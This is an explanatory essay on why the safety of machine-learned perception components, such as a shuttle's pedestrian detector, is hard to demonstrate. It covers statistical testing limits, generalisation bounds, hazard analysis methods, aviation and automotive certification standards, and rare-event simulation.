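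Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Whether real traffic has such a tail is an empirical question, and his slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more definite in the later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all, and that retraining does not always fix those they do catch. He thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it at all.

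Ordinary software also has a long tail of rare faults. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third. In a system with 5,000 such faults, they would together cause about one failure a year, and repairing one would reduce that rate by one part in 5,000. Repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would reduce the failure rate as much as repairing a thousand of the rare ones, so the number of bugs testers find is a poor guide to how much safer the system has become.

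### More combinations than anyone can drive

The long tail exists partly because ordinary conditions can combine in so many ways. If engineers describe a street scene by 20 conditions, such as the weather, the light and the speed of the nearest cyclist, and allow five values for each, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A shuttle that encountered a new one every second would need about three million years to get through them all. Many combinations are impossible or differ in ways that do not matter, but even if engineers ruled out 99.9 percent of them, the shuttle would still need about 3,000 years for the rest.

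Testers therefore often aim to cover every pair of values instead. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations in all. Since one scene covers 190 of these, fewer than a hundred well-chosen scenes can cover them all. Such a set is good at finding faults that two conditions trigger together. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, coverage measures how much of the input space testers have exercised, and even full coverage leaves the probability of a crash unknown. They also call it arbitrary to divide a continuous quantity such as speed into a few values.

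The list of conditions is itself incomplete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type of scenario can always be found. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A test plan that lists people, poles and stop signs could cover every combination of the three without distinguishing these cases.

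Engineers in other fields often fill such gaps by assuming continuity. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this reasoning does not work for software, which fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much stress. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) proposes checking a trained network for continuity directly. Between two neighbouring training examples, engineers would find the point where the network's output departs furthest from a straight line drawn between its outputs at the two examples. If the departure is small, the network behaves well in between. If it is large, they collect a new example at that point and retrain. This provides evidence about inputs that nobody sampled, but it assumes that the correct answer also changes smoothly, which is not true of the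 stop sign, and it does not apply to situations outside the range of the training examples.

### What a generalisation bound covers

Learning theory approaches the same problem through generalisation bounds, which use a model's measured error rate to set an upper limit on its error rate on new inputs. In the simplest case, developers test a finished detector on n independent images that it did not train on. With 95 percent confidence, its true error rate is at most the measured rate plus √(ln 20 / 2n). For 100,000 images the extra term is about 0.004, so a detector that misses 1 percent of the people in the test misses at most 1.4 percent of people in general. A bound based on the training error needs a larger extra term, because training selected the model for its fit to those images.

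"In general" here means in images from the same distribution. Dietterich stresses that the guarantees apply only there, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in a region that the data covered poorly. For example, if 1 percent of the test images show people at dusk, a detector with an overall miss rate of 1 percent could be missing every one of them. If an operator then started an evening service, the miss rate could approach 100 percent, even though the bound would still be correct for the original distribution.

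### When the distribution changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for a changed distribution. They call the original distribution the source (S) and the new one the target (T). For a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

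For a shuttle moving from daytime to evening service, the terms are as follows.

- ε_S(h) is the error rate on daytime images, which the developers can estimate beforehand.
- D is the divergence between the two distributions. Take any two classifiers of the same general kind as h, and compare how often they disagree by day with how often they disagree in the evening. D is twice the largest difference that any such pair produces. Estimating it requires evening images, though nobody has to label them.
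- The square root allows for having only m images from each distribution. The number v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible this kind of classifier is. If v and m are both a million, the term comes to more than 20, although no error rate can exceed 1.
- λ is the smallest total, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier of this kind achieves. If no classifier does well both by day and in the evening, λ is large and training on daytime images cannot be expected to help.

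Measuring λ requires labelled evening images, and developers who had enough of them could measure the detector's evening error rate directly, without the bound. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the case of practical interest, which is reasonable when people look much the same after dark. For an unforeseen event, developers cannot measure D either, because nobody knows what to photograph.

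The bound may be useless even when the developers know every term. Brightness alone separates most day images from most night images. If some classifier of the relevant kind could separate them perfectly, and another gave every image the same answer, D would take its maximum value of 2. Half of that is 1, so the bound would allow any error rate at night, up to 100 percent. The detector might still work well at night, because a large D removes the guarantee but does not show that the detector will fail.

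### Can a machine learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

If engineers cannot limit the error on unfamiliar inputs, they might at least want the shuttle to notice such inputs and stop. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any algorithm can reliably learn to do this. The algorithm trains only on labeled familiar images. In use, it receives familiar and unfamiliar images in unknown proportions and must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. The task counts as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate as the training data grow, at a speed that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

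If every pair is allowed, no algorithm can do this, because the familiar and the unfamiliar can overlap. For example, the people in two towns may look the same on camera, but one town may also have many shop mannequins on the pavement that are indistinguishable from people in the images. The best response to such an image may be to flag it in the town with mannequins and to label it a pedestrian in the other. The training images are the same in both towns, so the algorithm produces the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong in one of them however many training images are used.

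*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that even when overlap is ruled out, the task is learnable for classifiers built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The connection with Good-Turing makes this plausible. A large enough sample from a finite set of inputs will contain nearly everything familiar, so whatever is absent is probably unfamiliar. If the set is infinite, much that is familiar may be missing from any sample, and there is no way to tell it from the unfamiliar using the sample alone. Digital images are finite in number, but a one-megapixel colour image has about 10⁷˒²⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so no real training set comes close to covering them.

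Other conditions for learnability are more useful. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, the task is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, a single classifier must be close to the best possible both at classifying familiar inputs and at flagging unfamiliar ones, whichever unfamiliar distribution turns up. Fang and colleagues also find the task learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect any detection algorithm to work everywhere.

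These theorems do not show whether a particular detector will fail on a particular street, which has to be tested by experiment. In them, an input is "unfamiliar" if it belongs to a class absent from training. The person behind the umbrella is still a pedestrian, so a detector could meet this definition perfectly without flagging them.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Another approach is to map the conditions that the data cover and allow the system to operate only under those conditions. Experts usually write an operational design domain as a list of permitted ranges. Suppose the shuttle's developers have data from foggy days and clear nights. A list that permits fog and night also permits foggy nights, for which they have no data.

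Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record i is a point in a space of measured quantities, such as visibility and time of day. A new condition x has an affinity αᵢ(x) to that record, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. The overall affinity is

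α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

so affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two nearby records combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition lies inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the developers set using held-out records and an agreed limit on how often the domain may wrongly exclude a valid condition. If they also have records that they know lie outside, the method narrows the curves until all of those fall below the threshold.

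With narrow enough curves, foggy nights would now fall outside the domain. But being inside it only means that somebody has recorded similar conditions, not that the network works in them. The method also merges near-duplicates without counting them, so recording a condition once has the same effect as recording it a thousand times. Someone still has to choose the quantities that define the domain, and a domain defined by visibility, rainfall and time of day leaves out umbrellas. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases in perception by reference to the distribution of the training data itself, which is closer to the network's input.

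### Models that have seen a great deal

Much of this theory is pessimistic because it allows for every possible distribution, including many that would never occur on a street. Large models pretrained on huge, varied image collections often cope well with scenes that are missing from any driving log. Open umbrellas, for example, are common in photographs even if the shuttle's cameras never recorded one. In the terms of the changed-distribution bound, a model that recognises people both by day and at night is evidence that λ is small. Starting from such a model is probably the most effective step the shuttle's makers could take to address gaps in their own data.

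Afterwards they would have a better average. Training usually aims at average performance, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. Averages also hide weak spots that are not especially rare. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a modern object detector on driving images and estimated its performance separately for each situation, defined by conditions such as weather and lighting. A single failure probability for detecting people had hidden both situations where the detector performed poorly and situations with too little data. Their method reports the lack of data as an uncertainty of W/(r + W) after r observations, where W is a constant. With W = 2, the uncertainty is 1 with no observations and 0.1 after 18.

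Separate figures for each situation also help when the mix of situations changes. If a detector misses 0.5 percent of people by day and 10 percent at dusk, its overall miss rate is about 1 percent when dusk makes up a twentieth of its work and over 5 percent when it makes up half. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) likewise builds the operational profile into its measure of reliability, the probability of misclassification per random input. A situation that nobody has listed has no figure to include in such a calculation.

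Suppose a pretrained detector handles 99 of every 100 new scenes correctly, and one scene in 200 is new, as in the shuttle log. It will mishandle a new scene about once in 20,000 scenes, or once in 333 hours if the shuttle meets one scene a minute. Most of these mistakes may be harmless. But to show that new scenes cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the developers would need about nine million new scenes without a collision. At one new scene every 200 minutes, that would take 30 million hours, the same time needed to test the whole shuttle directly.

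## What hazard analysis and certification documents attest

Regulators approve new aircraft after far fewer than 30 million hours of testing. They mostly examine the engineers' analyses of what could go wrong and records of how people designed, reviewed and tested the aircraft. These documents have to support the part of the safety claim that testing cannot.

### Looking for what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a machine one part at a time. For each part, analysts write down how it could fail, how the failure would affect the whole machine, and what would reveal or contain it. If a connector on the shuttle's camera corrodes, the picture may freeze, but the software can notice that the frames are identical and stop the shuttle. The pedestrian detector could miss a person, report one who isn't there, or misjudge where a person is. Analysts then rank the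 failures by severity and likelihood. They can use repair records to estimate how likely the connector is to fail, but for the detector they have only its error rate on test images.

A fault tree works backwards from an accident, such as the shuttle hitting a person, through the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose someone steps in front of the shuttle once every ten hours, the detector misses one such person in a thousand, and a separate obstacle brake also misses one in a thousand. A collision requires all three events, so the tree gives 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour.

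That multiplication is valid only if the detector and the brake fail independently. Suppose both work perfectly in dry weather, but each misses one person in twenty in heavy rain, when 2 percent of encounters happen. Each still misses one person in a thousand overall (0.02 × 0.05). But both miss the same person in 0.02 × 0.05² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, which is fifty times the rate calculated in the tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can add it to the tree only if they have identified rain as a possible cause.

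Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team applies a fixed set of guidewords to whatever passes between the parts of a system to identify possible faults. In the shuttle, for example, the detector sends a list of people to the planning software. "No" suggests an empty list when someone is in the road, "less" suggests a list with one person when there are two, and "other than" suggests a child reported as a litter bin. "Late" suggests a position that is half a second old, and a shuttle moving at 5 metres a second travels 2.5 metres in that time.

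No part fails and every message is correct in the accident where the crossing attendant steps back to the kerb and expects the traffic to keep waiting. Nancy Leveson of MIT designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to catch accidents like this as well as ordinary breakdowns. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the machine. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. The command "move off" is dangerous while the attendant is still holding the traffic. The analysts then ask why the software would give that command, and find that it treats a clear road as permission to go. They can find this only if the diagram includes the attendant as one of the people who control the shuttle.

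### How much do analysts miss?

In a 2015 experiment by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that the two gave similar results. The evidence for STPA's advantage is therefore mixed, and some of it comes from students. Neither comparison can show how many hazards all the methods missed, because nobody had a complete list to check against.

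The overlap between two separate analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so both teams would have missed 10. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

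The estimate is probably too low, because hazards that are obvious to one team tend to be obvious to the other. The National Academies recommend that several teams independently write requirements for a learned component, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement is some evidence, but two teams with the same training and blind spots would also agree. For example, both will leave out the attendant if neither has visited the street on a school morning.

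A traditional safety case assumes that analysts have examined all the hazards and that the design will then stay fixed until the next certification cycle, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). For a learned component, even a complete list of failures would leave out conditions that trigger them. An FMEA team would readily list "detector misses a person" and work out the consequences correctly. But the guidewords are about messages and commands, so they would not lead the team to consider that an open umbrella could cause the detector to miss someone.

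### The unknown unsafe area

The car industry's ISO 26262 standard deals with malfunctions. But a shuttle can fail to detect a person behind an umbrella even when its cameras, chips and code all work as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise because the intended design is inadequate for some situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It calls whatever sets off the dangerous behaviour a triggering condition, and it divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas.

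| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crosses in daylight, and tests show that the shuttle stops | Testers have found that the shuttle misses people behind open umbrellas |
| Unknown | Two people carry a mattress across the road; nobody has tested this, but the shuttle would stop | The crossing attendant, before anyone has thought of them |

Developers deal with the known unsafe area by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They could retrain the detector on umbrellas or keep the shuttle in the depot when it rains, and then test again. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by analysing possible triggering conditions, running randomised tests and simulations, driving long distances and watching vehicles in service. Each dangerous situation they find moves into the known area, where they can work on it.

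ISO 21448 allows some scenarios to remain in the unknown unsafe area if developers can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. They set a criterion for acceptable risk, derive a target from it, such as a number of hours without a dangerous event, and make that argument once they have met the target. The limits on testing apply to this target too. Dividing scenarios into four areas also doesn't show how fast developers will find the unknown ones. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of driving moved about 1 percent of them into the known area.

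### Rigour by criticality

Airliner software follows a standard called DO-178C. Engineers first work out the worst effect that a failure could have, and the answer sets a level from A to E. Higher levels require more objectives, meaning specific things that the developer has to show, and more thorough tests. (Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety, has no objectives.)

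| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |

None of these objectives measures how often the software fails. An airliner's safety assessment gives failure rates for hardware but only a level for software, and DO-178C does not allow anyone to convert that level into a rate.

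ISO 26262 works in a similar way. Analysts rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Hitting a pedestrian in a town centre would get the worst rating on all three, and therefore the highest level, D, because the injury may be fatal, people are near the road on almost every trip, and the shuttle has no driver to take over. Level D sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for random hardware faults and lists recommended methods for software, many of which, as Salay and Czarnecki showed, do not apply to a neural network.

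Two of the methods are especially important in ordinary software, and one of them is tracing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how DO-178C requires developers at level A to trace every system requirement to source code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If code serves no requirement, auditors record a finding against the developer even if the code works correctly.

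The other is coverage, which shows whether the tests have exercised the logic. Take the instruction "if an object is close and the shuttle is moving, brake". At level A, testers need at least three cases: one where both conditions hold, one where only the object is close, and one where only the shuttle is moving. If a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", the second and third cases would expose the mistake.

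A neural network can pass both the traceability and coverage checks without anyone learning much about it. The program that runs the network is a loop of multiplications and additions, which is easy to trace to the requirement "run the network". But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Coverage doesn't help either, because every image passes through the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. A photograph of an empty street would be enough, even though it would not show whether the detector can recognise people.

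### What the newer documents ask for

Standards bodies and regulators have responded by asking for different evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. The National Academies describe the case as covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations, with evidence and reasoning for every claim. UL 4600 gives assessors a long list of topics that a good argument should address, but the strength of the argument depends on the developer's evidence. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or a driving test that the vehicle must pass.

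ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the car industry's two safety standards to components that use AI. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the component, manage the data set as carefully as a design, and argue that the component's remaining errors will not make the vehicle unsafe. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. A paper from France, *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, by Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, recommends requirements for the AI components of fully autonomous urban shuttles and delivery robots, a case very close to the running example.

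The most detailed proposals come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom, and tests of each level up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The shuttle's makers would first define the domain, for example one route in daylight at up to 20 kilometres an hour. They would then set requirements for the images, such as how many people should appear in each kind of light and how accurate the labels must be, and keep a separate set of images for the final test. After training, they would check the detector's performance and robustness, and freeze it. They would also have to show that it behaved no worse on the shuttle's chip than on the training computers. After that, they would install it in the shuttle and run the usual system tests.

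EASA calls this discipline "learning assurance". One of its objectives, LM-04, is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which would not protect a shuttle that moved from daytime to evening service. EASA also wants evidence that behaviour is stable across the whole domain, including edge cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports, citing EASA's own paper, that statistical testing cannot supply this evidence because no finite test set can certify a complete input space. This is the right evidence to require, but nobody has a general method of producing it for a camera system.

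EASA set out these objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024 and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. Binding rules are still pending. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that it deliberately set two limits. The proposal initially restricts how critical an AI system may be, and it does not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position and considers "black box" systems unsuitable on board aircraft. The comment period closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not published its responses in September,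 and a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, the agency also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and "Level 3" systems, which may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). These AI levels describe how much a system does without people and are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which describe how much harm a failure could cause.

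### How critical may a learned component be?

Aircraft makers are waiting for ED-324, which SAE International will publish in America as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, has worked on it since the committee was formed in 2019. The document is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, then moved the target to June 2026. The working group's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a date of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in June 2027.

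The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments on the first ballot alone, which helps explain the delay. According to the slides, the first issue will cover only supervised learning that is complete before the system enters service. It will leave out information security and will not apply above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA too will at first accept only applications whose learned parts are below level B.

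Level C is therefore the highest level that regulators and industry have so far judged reachable. It suits a function whose failure would be "major", a category in which the probability of failure must stay below about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit for catastrophic failures is ten thousand times stricter. If the shuttle were an aircraft, a pedestrian detector with no backup would be at level A, and its makers would have no accepted route to approval.

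The best-documented American case is one level lower still. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed too much computing. The company and the FAA chose the function as a trial because it is only advisory, which puts it at level D. They agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the network's domain, the training data and process, and test results. The task was also unusually easy to specify. Engineers can presumably check the network against the old algorithm on any input, as they can with the look-up tables behind an aircraft collision avoidance system, whereas they have no algorithm that can tell them whether a photograph contains a person.

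The FAA is concerned that the draft pays more attention to the development process than to the finished model. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the model itself, such as its expected error, their confidence in that figure, how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover the domain. This seems fair, because a good process counts as evidence when similar processes have produced good results before, and nobody has that record yet for learned components. But the FAA's alternative relies on measurement, which is subject to the limits of testing and generalisation bounds.

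### What a certificate asserts

An authority that certifies the shuttle would assert only that a specified version, used within a specified domain, meets stated requirements. It would not assert a collision rate unless one of those requirements set a rate and the evidence supported it. It also would not assert that the requirements were the right ones, which would remain a judgement made by the people who wrote and approved them.

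The version matters because any change can invalidate the evidence. Zietsman describes how aviation handles this for developers' software tools under the DO-330 standard. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If only its operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant analyses the impact and renews whatever part of the approval no longer holds. EASA would treat learned components similarly, so moving the same network to a different chip would require a new analysis.

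This is hard to reconcile with what learned components need on a public street. The National Academies conclude that a system in an open world will keep encountering new things, so its developers must keep collecting data and retraining it. If the shuttle's makers retrain the detector to recognise people behind umbrellas, the new version may well be safer, but the certificate describes the old one. Retraining can also change most of the weights at once, so the makers cannot easily limit the impact analysis to how the detector handles umbrellas. Lee and colleagues describe a worse position for products built on another company's language model, because the supplier may update the model and the product's owner has no control over the update.

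EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, ties the evidence for an AI system to its "declared operational domain", so a person or a monitor has to detect when the shuttle leaves that domain. Darkness is easy to detect, but detecting fog or standing water may require a camera and another learned component. The National Academies warn that such a detector will make errors too. If it misses a change, the shuttle could be operating outside the conditions on its certificate while its software reports normal operation.

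### The record of certified aircraft

A good objection to the concern about failure rates is that airliners are extremely safe, even though nobody has proved that their flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. If regulators accepted good process as enough for aircraft software, it may seem unreasonable to ask the makers of a shuttle for more.

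Aircraft software has an impressive safety record, but that record counts only crashes caused by software failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements called for, so these accidents count as failures of the hazard analysis behind the requirements, not of the software. In 2008, the flight-control software of a Qantas Airbus A330 mishandled bursts of false sensor data and pitched the aircraft down twice, injuring more than a hundred people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. That rate, roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is low but well above one in a billion. The accident does not appear in a record of crashes because the aircraft landed safely.

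The record also can't confirm the target for any single program. A type with 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 15 million hours a year. By the 3/n rule, it would need 200 years without a catastrophe to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the industry as a whole has accumulated billions of hours, which are strong evidence that something about the way people build and operate this software works. Whether the shuttle's makers can rely on that evidence depends on which parts of building and operating the software are responsible.

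One possible explanation is prior understanding. Engineers know how an aircraft responds to its controls, can specify what the software should do, and can review the code against that specification. In conservative Bayesian inference, those reviews support a high prior probability c that the software has no critical faults. This explanation fits the evidence well, but it applies less well than the others to AI systems such as the pedestrian detector, which has no such specification and which its developers already know makes mistakes.

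Aircraft makers also change their designs conservatively. They reuse designs that have flown for millions of hours and alter them as little as they can, so much of the old evidence still applies. The 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong when a modest-looking change interacts with the rest of the aircraft. A shuttle company could choose to change its software rarely, and the FAA's plan to begin with low-criticality functions is similarly conservative. But the National Academies warn that small changes to data or model parameters can have very large effects on how a system with learned components behaves, so a long record for one version of a detector is weaker evidence about the next. Success at level D is also weak evidence for level A. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the pilots can ignore it, so nobody learns how often a more critical function would have caused an accident.

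The aviation industry also learns quickly from its problems. Crews and mechanics report faults that harmed nobody, investigators publish what they find, and authorities can order repairs or ground a fleet. A shuttle operator could adopt these practices immediately, but they work best when somebody notices the error. Pilots see when an aircraft's instruments disagree, whereas if the shuttle's detector misses a person who then steps back onto the kerb, the shuttle drives on and its log shows an empty road. The operator would need an independent sensor, or people checking the video, to discover the error.

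The objection succeeds against one demand, that a developer demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing before first use. Regulators have never required this before an aircraft's first flight, and it would be odd to start with shuttles. But they accepted other grounds for confidence, the strongest of which was that people understood what they had built.

### A gap between two disciplines

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events" and because nobody can guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. A learning algorithm will make more mistakes in rare situations if that reduces mistakes in common ones, whereas a safety engineer would often prefer the opposite trade-off.

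The committee found a similar mismatch in testing. Machine learning researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy in isolation, but safety depends on how the model behaves inside a particular machine in a particular place. The committee found little in the literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating learned components after integration. It adds that formal verification is orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use. It calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, which implies that neither has the answer yet.

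The committee's own proposal begins with a catalogue of scenarios. Developers would divide the shuttle's domain into situations such as turning across a busy crossing, set an accuracy target for each based on the possible harm, and collect enough data to meet it. A separate team would write its own data requirements and run the tests. Separate targets would keep good performance in common scenarios from hiding bad performance in dangerous ones, and developers could start using this approach now. The committee wants the catalogue to be exhaustive, but as Hauer and colleagues observed, someone can always find another type of scenario.

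Each learned component would have a novelty detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, to cover whatever the catalogue leaves out. Developers could test the detector by leaving some known kinds of object, such as scooters and wheelchairs, out of the training data and counting how many it flags. By varying how many kinds they leave out, they could also estimate how well it would detect things nobody has seen yet. That estimate is valid only if the omitted kinds are representative of future surprises, which the committee concludes nobody can check before deployment. The crossing attendant would be a different kind of surprise, because the detector would correctly recognize a pedestrian and raise no alarm.

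## Simulation and targeted search for rare failures

A simulator lets developers test many more situations than a fleet could drive through. Without risking injury to anyone, the shuttle's makers can use a thousand computers at once to simulate people stepping into its path at any time of day and in any weather.

Suppose the shuttle hits one in a million of the people who step in front of it, and each simulation run plays out one such encounter under randomly drawn conditions. In 100 million runs, the makers would see about 100 collisions. A count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10, so they would know the rate to within about 10 percent. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the failure probability. A relative standard error of ε requires about 1/(με²) runs, which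 here is 10⁶/0.1² = 10⁸. Even to support an upper limit of one in a million, the makers would need 3 million collision-free runs, by the 3/n rule.

If each run takes ten seconds, 10⁸ runs would occupy the thousand computers for 12 days. That may be practical once, but the makers would have to repeat the runs after every software change, and testing for a failure rate a thousand times lower would take over 30 years. Nearly all of that time would go to runs in which the shuttle stops normally.

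### Drawing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling saves runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in the street, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real operation and q(x) the probability that the testers give them. The testers draw conditions from q, simulate the encounter, and give each collision a weight of p(x)/q(x). After n runs, their estimate is

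μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 if it does not.

Suppose low sun shines straight into the shuttle's camera in one encounter in 1,000. The shuttle hits the person in one in 1,000 of these encounters and never hits anyone otherwise, so the true rate is again one in a million. If the testers put glare into half of their runs, each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 200,000 runs, they would see about 100 collisions, and their estimate would be 100 × 0.002/200,000 = 10⁻⁶. They get the same 10 percent accuracy with 500 times fewer runs.

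The weights are accurate only if p(x) is accurate. If glare actually occurs in one encounter in 500, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, and more runs would not reveal the error. Salako and Muhammad remark that such methods typically need fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

### A failure that the sampling misses

The testers chose glare because they suspected it. Suppose the shuttle also hits people behind umbrellas in four of every million encounters, always in rain, when there is no glare. The true collision rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. The 100,000 runs without glare would contain 0.4 umbrella collisions on average, so two times out of three the testers would see none. They would then report a rate of 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10 percent, although the true rate is five times higher. If they did see one umbrella collision, its weight would be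 about 2, and it would raise the estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Arief and colleagues prove that testers can miss failures without any warning even in a very simple case, a bell-shaped distribution with failures in both tails. Testers who sample around one tail will usually get a good estimate of that tail alone, and the error they calculate from their own results will look acceptable even though they have missed the other tail.

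In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends still drawing some of the runs from normal conditions as a precaution. This helps against large oversights. In the shuttle example, 100,000 ordinary runs would probably expose any failure mode with a rate above 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the umbrella's rate is well below that. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, DNV found that targeted sampling gave tighter upper limits on the failure probability than plain sampling. DNV adds that such a limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are right.

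Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a deliberately wide boundary around all the failures, then calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from the enlarged region. Their guarantee that no failure falls outside the boundary depends on a geometric assumption, roughly that making a dangerous situation worse in every respect never makes it safe. This is reasonable for speed and braking distance but doubtful for a camera, which may fail to detect a person in a grey coat against a grey wall, then detect them against a darker one.

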